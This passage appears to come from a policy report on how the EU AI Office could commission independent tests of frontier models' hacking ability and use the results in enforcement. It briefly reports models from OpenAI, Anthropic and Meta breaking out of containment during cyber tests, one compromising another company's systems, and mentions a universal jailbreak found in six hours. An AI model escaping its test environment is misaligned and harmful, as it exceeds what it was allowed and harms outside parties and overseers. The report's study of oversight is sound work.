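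By mid-October Anthropic had begun to keep its promise. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started work and would publish its results, and that SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture were also acting as evaluators. Anthropic was also in early talks with Hugging Face. One of Anthropic's conditions for independence is that an evaluator hold no equity in the company it evaluates. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the METR team has six people and that Anthropic can require it to redact some sensitive findings.

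Charnock and colleagues want such assessments to run continuously, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. The developer would see each report first and could remove only narrowly defined sensitive information. The assessor would keep control of the text and say whether any removal affected the conclusions. Serious problems that the developer left unresolved would go to its board and, as the practice matures, to a government body.

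One measure discussed for reassuring developers is an exit clause, which could let a company withdraw before the findings are published. This would undermine the other measures, because if companies withdrew whenever the news was bad, the public would read only good reports. Developers' fear is reasonable, since a company that volunteers for scrutiny takes on legal and reputational risks that a less cooperative competitor avoids. A legal duty on every developer to undergo testing would address this more fairly.

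Embedded assessors might not add much to the running of hacking tests. Charnock and colleagues accept that tests of a finished model typically need only a remote connection. But an assessor inside the company could train the model further without the weights leaving the building, which would help with models that seem weak. The assessor could also compare the published score with the raw records.

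The clearest benefit of having an evaluator inside the company is that they can check containment before the test begins, whereas a remote evaluator usually has to take it on trust. OpenAI's and Anthropic's break-ins both happened during tests of hacking ability, and in August there were reports that a Meta model had also reached the internet during cyber testing and compromised another company's systems.

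### Hungary's proposal

In an informal discussion paper in October, Hungary proposed a Frontier AI Safety Team of EU experts. The team would join in while a company is still developing and testing a model, assess the risks and, if necessary, slow or stop the work. On 1 December, Hungary's minister for science and technology, Zoltán Tanács, urged EU governments to act together (Bede, 2026, *Tanács Zoltán*). He argued that developers' voluntary commitments are not enough.

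A public team would remove the developer's power to choose its assessors, and it would have the authority that METR lacks. But the current AI Act would hardly support such a team. Article 92 allows the Commission to test models but not to halt their development, and the Act mostly does not regulate research before release. Hungary's plan would therefore need a new law or the companies' consent.

Placing two experts at each of ten developers would also take twenty people, about half the size of the AI Office's safety unit. Most of them would have to work in the United States, where an export order like the one of June 2026 could end their access overnight. A smaller version seems more realistic, in which the Commission chooses some of the assessors whom companies have already agreed to admit.

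### What changed for pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on what happens when a company stops choosing and paying its auditor comes from industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. The plants had to have their pollution audited every year, and each hired its own auditor. In a two-year experiment, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a new system (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

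Under that system the plants no longer picked their auditors, who were assigned at random and received a fixed fee from a central fund. Technical staff repeated the measurements at some of the plants, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings had been accurate. The other plants carried on as before.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke, when 59 percent actually did. Their readings clustered just below the legal limit. Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to falsely pass a plant. Auditors who worked under both systems at once were also more truthful under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from using more honest people.

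The new audits changed what the auditors reported and also led the plants to pollute less. Their emissions fell by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other group, enough to move an average plant from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd if emissions were normally distributed.

The experiment is strong evidence that a conflict of interest can ruin an audit. It can't separate the effects of random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements, because the plants in the treatment group got all three together. A regulator that copied only the central fund might get an effect much smaller than 80 percent.

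The size of the effect probably won't carry over to AI either. Auditors in Gujarat wrote down false numbers, but no published comparison of hacking results has shown a developer or an evaluator doing that. METR and Irregular also have international reputations to lose, so they have more reason to be careful than a local firm little known elsewhere. However, a lenient choice of test is harder to expose than a false reading. A technician can measure a chimney's emissions again, but there is no agreed correct test for dangerous hacking ability.

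Assigning evaluators at random would also be difficult, because only a handful of organisations can properly test a frontier model's hacking ability, whereas Gujarat had plenty of auditors who could all take the same readings. Evaluators need the developer to give them the model, so even one on a public salary would have to stay on good terms with the company unless the law guaranteed access. In the EU, the Commission can use its power under Article 92 to guarantee access to models on the market.

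The repeat measurements would transfer best to the AI Office, which could afford them. Suppose an evaluator had distorted 5 of its 20 results for developers. If the Office repeated 4 of the 20, chosen at random, it would have a 72 percent chance of including at least one distorted result. It would need the same version of the model, the same tools and enough attempts to tell a distortion from bad luck. This is still far less work than testing all twenty models, and the evaluator wouldn't know in advance which results the Office would check.

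### Looking back at old contracts

If the Commission disqualified every expert who had a contract with a developer during the look-back period, it would lose most of the people who know how to do these evaluations. METR, Irregular, SecureBio, Apollo Research and Trajectory Labs have all worked on models under arrangements with OpenAI or Anthropic. Even UK AISI and CAISI get access to most of the models they test through agreements with the developers.

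METR is a good test of the rule. It takes no fee for its assessments of Anthropic's models, but it says that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it access and free tokens, which it also uses in its own research. It also gives technical assistance to the AI Office. A strict official would count the unpaid agreement as a contract and exclude METR, while a lenient one would see no payment and overlook how valuable free use of the best models is to a research organisation.

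SecureBio is in a more awkward position because it tested GPT-6 Astra's knowledge of biology, works for Anthropic as an evaluator, and belongs to the group that the Commission is paying to build tests for biological and chemical risks. If the Commission appointed SecureBio to evaluate an OpenAI or Anthropic model, the developer could raise these contracts in its written objection. Developers could object to almost any experienced evaluator of hacking on the same grounds, so a strict independence rule would also give them an easy way to delay a test.

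Without these organisations, the Commission could turn to universities and ordinary security companies. Many of them can break into a network, but far fewer have experience of getting a model to show its full ability, and tests by those without that experience would tend to understate what models can do. Excluding the experienced evaluators to avoid a bias in the developer's favour could therefore introduce a different error that also favours the developer. Waiting out the 12 months is unattractive too, because an evaluator that refused developers' work for a year would miss several generations of models.

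The Commission should consider what an evaluator's contracts with AI companies were for. An evaluator shouldn't test a model for the Commission if it has already tested that model for the developer, since it would be checking its own work, or if it earns much of its income from that developer. Work for a competitor is less serious but still matters, because the evaluator might judge the model harshly to please its client. A small, finished contract with a different company should seldom matter if the evaluator has declared it.

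The Commission could also rely less on any one evaluator's integrity. People with recent industry contracts could build the ranges and tune the tools, while the Office's own staff ran the attempts, kept the raw records and decided how to score them. For a very important model, the Commission could appoint two teams with different clients and let neither see the other's results until both had finished. That would roughly double the cost, and the Office would still need enough skilled staff to notice if both teams had made the same mistake.

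## What a test result proves in an enforcement case

The AI Act doesn't prohibit models that are good at hacking, so the Commission can't fine a developer just because two independent teams find that its model can take over a defended company network. Unless the developer obstructed the investigation, the Commission has to show that the developer assessed the risk badly, did too little to reduce it or supplied incorrect information. A test score can support any of these charges but seldom proves one.

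### From a score to a breach

In the earlier example, the model broke into a simulated network only when the AI Office gave it more time than the developer had. This shows that the developer's test missed something. But Article 55 requires state-of-the-art methods, not correct results, so the Office also needs to show that competent testers were already allowing more time when the developer ran its test.

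*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) gives the Office some standards to apply. A test must be accurate in its own setting, be informative about the model's behaviour elsewhere, and give consistent results when others repeat it. Developers must also work at least as hard to bring out a model's ability as the attackers in their risk scenarios would.

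That last rule gives developers a possible defence. A company whose scenario assumes a lone beginner can argue that no beginner would have run the model for as long as the Office did. The Office would then have to argue that the scenario was too mild, which no test of the model can settle. But the Code's rules on protecting models from theft describe a much stronger attacker, equivalent to about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million for one operation. A developer that guards its model against such a team would struggle to explain why it expected only beginners to misuse the model.

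To prove that a developer did too little to reduce the risk, the Office has to test the product that customers get, with its safeguards on. The Code requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure" but does not define how robust that is. UK AISI's experts needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, which a lawyer could use to argue either that the safeguards were robust enough or that they weren't. The Office would also need evidence that the model gives attackers serious help once they bypass its safeguards. A weaker model sold to everyone without filters may be unlawful even if a very capable one that only a few vetted users can reach is lawful.

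To show that a developer supplied incorrect information, the most useful test is a repeat of the developer's own, on the same version of the model and with the same settings. If the developer reported 5 percent and the Office gets 40 percent, the developer needs to explain the difference. A different result on a different test proves much less, because both results can be accurate. The Office would still need the records of the original runs to tell a false report from a software fault, and evidence that the developer at least should have noticed the mistake. If the developer left out unfavourable tests, the records alone might prove that its answer was misleading.

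A score comes closest to proving a breach when a developer has claimed an exemption that depends on scores. A signatory can skip external testing for a new model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an older one, but only if it finds that the new model scores no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless differences. The Office can check this by running the benchmarks on both models. Signatories can also skip the Code's security measures for a model that is less capable than one anyone can download, and the Office can check that too. Breaking the Code does not automatically breach the Act, because a developer may comply with the Act by other means, but it would have to show what those were.

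Test results can also affect the size of a fine. Article 101 of the AI Act requires the Commission to consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, along with any commitments the developer made under a code of practice. A careless assessment is graver if the model can hack into hospital systems than if it is weak at hacking.

### No official danger line

Neither the Act nor the Code sets a hacking score above which the risk becomes unacceptable. The Office can therefore use test results to show that one model hacks better than another, but not that a model has crossed a legal limit.

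The Office can use a test result to hold developers to their own risk tiers. If a company's framework says that a model needs stronger safeguards once it can take over a network unaided, and the Office's test shows that the model can do this, the company has to add the safeguards or explain why the test doesn't count. A vague tier is harder to enforce this way, although the Office could object that the Code requires tiers to be measurable.

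Martino Lena thinks it is too optimistic to ask regulators for fixed safety standards when the technology changes so fast, and argues that better methods alone can't settle what "harmful" means. A fixed score would become outdated, but the Office could instead describe an attack, such as taking over a monitored hospital network for less than €10,000 in computing costs, and replace the tests for it as models improve. It could discuss a definition with developers in the Signatory Taskforce. According to the European Commission, the Code's signatories set up this group to apply the Code consistently, and the Office chairs it. Someone would still have to make the political decision about how much risk to accept.

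### The dual-trigger proposal

In a study for the Joint Research Centre, Vanschoren proposes a way to combine test results to decide which models belong in the systemic-risk category, a step that comes before any question of infringement. This is an outside expert's proposal, not the Commission's position. One trigger would be high general capability, and the other would be a demonstrated tendency towards a specific kind of harm, which testers would measure with safety benchmarks. Other studies in the same series cover capability and how widely people use a model.

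The cheap first stage would use general tests, and only strong models and those meant for sensitive fields would then be tested for particular risks. For cyber offence, Vanschoren points to CyberSecEval, a set of tests from Meta. Tests in this field measure, among other things, whether a model abuses code-execution tools, writes deceptive emails aimed at particular victims, and carries out attacks by itself. Human experts would also attack the model, since fixed tests miss unexpected behaviour. A group of specialists would set the threshold for the first stage, and the enforcement authorities would update the benchmarks about every six months.

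The Commission could already use such results, because Annex XIII of the Act lists benchmarks among the criteria for designating a model. They would also be better evidence of hacking ability than the amount of computing used in training.

The first stage, however, doesn't test for hacking, only for general ability and signs of manipulation and loss of control. A small model specially trained in hacking could score poorly on the general tests and never reach the cyber tests, unless its developer intended it for a sensitive field. The safety trigger is supposed to catch this kind of model. Adding a short set of capture-the-flag tasks to the first stage would largely fix this.

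Measuring tendencies is also less useful for hacking than for manipulation. A capable model that refuses every request looks safe, but someone could remove its refusal training, while a model that readily attempts hacking without the skill for it would do little serious harm. Vanschoren acknowledges that safety benchmarks are immature, expensive and quickly outdated, and doesn't propose a number for the threshold. Even if the scheme worked perfectly, it would establish only that a developer has the heavier duties, not that it has broken them.

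### How often a flagged model is dangerous

A test can make two kinds of mistake. It can miss a dangerous model, or it can flag a harmless one, for instance because the model takes over a range without defenders but would fail against a real security team. The chance that a flagged model is dangerous depends on both error rates and on how common dangerous models are:

P(dangerous if flagged) = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

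Here p is the share of models that are dangerous, s is the share of dangerous models that the test catches, and f is the share of harmless models that it wrongly flags.

In this example, which uses invented numbers, 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous. The test flags 80 of them and 90 of the 900 harmless ones, so 47 percent of the 170 flagged models are dangerous. Of the 830 models that the test clears, 20 are dangerous, or about 2 percent.

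| Invented case | Models flagged, out of 1,000 | Flagged models that are dangerous | Cleared models that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic example | 170 | 47% | 2.4% |
| Test with poor tools: catches 40%, wrongly flags 2% | 58 | 69% | 6.4% |
| Test that is too easy: catches 80%, wrongly flags 30% | 350 | 23% | 3.1% |
| Basic test, but half of all models are dangerous | 450 | 89% | 18% |

If the Commission acted against every flagged model in the basic example, it would be wrong more often than right. The same test is very good for deciding which models to examine more closely, because it reduces 1,000 models to 170 and keeps 80 of the 100 dangerous ones. An Office that has to watch thirty models a year would then have about five to examine in detail.

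A second test with the same error rates would flag 64 of the 80 dangerous models and 9 of the 90 harmless ones, so 88 percent of the models flagged twice would be dangerous. This holds only if the two tests' errors are unrelated. If neither test includes defenders, both may flag the same harmless models, and the second test adds little.

The test with poor tools misses 60 of the 100 dangerous models, and a model it clears is more than twice as likely to be dangerous as one cleared by the basic test. A laboratory that can't get models to show their full ability is likely to make this error. The test's flags are right more often than those of the basic test, so an official who checked only the flagged models would probably think it the better test.

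A clean result is also weaker evidence of safety for a leading model than for an average one, because a leading model is more likely to be dangerous. If half of all models are dangerous, 18 percent of those that pass the test are dangerous too. A developer would surely still advertise a clean result from the AI Office, so the Office should say what it tested and how hard it tried.

### Whether the evidence would survive in court

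Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169* confirms that developers can go to the EU courts to challenge any decision the Commission makes under the Act, including requests for access, requests for better safeguards and fines. The Commission needs a serious and substantiated concern to request better safeguards, and a sound test result could provide much of the evidence for one. To impose a fine, it needs proof of an infringement.

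A dispute about vacuum cleaners shows how a test method can fail in court. The Commission had based an energy label on tests with an empty dust container. Dyson said this put its bagless machines at a disadvantage. In 2015 the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, accepted the Commission's explanation that no reliable, accurate and reproducible test with a dust-filled container existed, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union (2015). The Court of Justice sent the case back because the General Court had misrepresented Dyson's evidence on reproducibility, according to Agence Europe's *Court of Justice asks General Court to re-examine Dyson case*. In 2018 the General Court annulled the labelling rules because the test didn't reflect real use, according to a later press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union.

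Dyson challenged a rule, not a fine, and relied on a directive that required the test to reflect normal use. The AI Act has no such requirement for the Commission's evaluations, but a developer could still make much the same argument about a cyber range without defenders. Since results against human defenders are hard to repeat, the Office could run most attempts against programmed defences and a few against people, and report the two sets separately.

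The Office should define a result as reproducible if repeat tests produce a success rate within a stated range, rather than the same outcome each time. If a model's true success rate is 6 percent, a developer that repeats the test ten times has a 54 percent chance of seeing no success. The Office should also save every command from a successful attack so that experts can replay it on a copy of the network. A replay would prove that the attack works, but it wouldn't show how often the model would find it.

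The Office needs to keep its test tasks secret so that developers can't train on them, but a company has a right to see the evidence against it. Under the European Commission's July regulation, that right doesn't cover the Commission's internal documents. The Commission might classify its tasks as internal documents, but a judge would be very unlikely to accept a fine based on a test that nobody on the company's side could examine.

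The regulation's rules for outside experts named by the company offer a compromise. The Commission can require these experts to read the documents on its premises. They may use the documents only for the case and may not show them to the company. If an expert joins the company within three years of the investigation, both the expert and the company must tell the Commission. These rules protect the tasks fairly well, but the experts can't be made to forget a clever solution. The Office should probably retire any task it has used as evidence and keep others that it never discloses.

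By the time a case reaches court, the developer may have replaced the model several times. The developer can still be fined for the old version, but the Office has to prove which version it tested. The Code requires developers to keep descriptions of the model and its tests for ten years, but not a working copy. The Office should therefore record a fingerprint of the version at the start and ask the developer to preserve that version. An update may also lead the Commission to reopen a closed case, which it can do if a model's systemic risk changes significantly or if the developer's information turns out to be wrong.

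If better tools show in 2027 that a model from 2026 was dangerous, this doesn't prove that the developer was negligent. A court would have to judge the developer by the methods available in 2026, so the Office needs a dated record of what good testers were doing at the time.

An old test result can also be useful because, once the Office sends its findings to a developer, the developer can no longer say that it didn't know. A signatory would probably also have to update its Model Report. If a developer receives a credible result and does nothing, the Commission's case becomes much easier to prove, even if the developer's first assessment was reasonable.

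### Whether occasional tests improve developers' reports

The prospect of a test could make developers report more carefully, even if the AI Office never tests their models. The threat of a fine alone may not deter them much. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the Office tests one model in ten, notices an understated risk 80 percent of the time and proves negligence in half of those cases. A developer that understates a risk then has a 4 percent chance of a fine. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million, so the expected cost is €24 million, or less than half a day's turnover. A forced withdrawal of the model or a public scandal could cost far more.

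Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, argues that early action changes companies' behaviour. The Digital Services Act's rules took effect for the largest online platforms in August 2023. Within months, the Commission opened proceedings against X, and later against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta. None of the early cases led to a fine in the first year, but Christoph writes that platforms began to take compliance more seriously. This is plausible, but Christoph offers no measurements, and the Commission was investigating companies' conduct, not independently testing their claims.

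The pollution experiment in Gujarat is stronger evidence that checks make reports more truthful, although it introduced repeat measurements alongside other changes. It also studied hired auditors, whereas AI developers report on themselves.

Developers already face some risk that outside tests will contradict their own. After release, the Code requires signatories to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable model on the market, including a version with the fewest safeguards. Models that count as similarly safe are exempt. Signatories set the criteria for choosing the evaluators, but they may not retaliate against those who follow the rules, and they can normally delay publication of the findings by no more than 30 business days. If evaluators make good use of this access, the Office could save its own tests for models where their results differ from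 the developer's.

The threat of a test could also make reports vaguer. A developer that fears being contradicted may replace "failed in all fifty attempts" with "showed limited capability", which nobody can disprove. The Office can counter this by requiring every report to state the number of attempts, the token budget and the success rate.

The Office could also measure the effect of telling developers in advance that it will test their models. It could tell half of the developers, chosen at random, that it will test their next model, then compare how thoroughly the two groups tested their own models and how they rated the risk. With only about ten developers, the comparison would reveal a large effect but probably not a small one.
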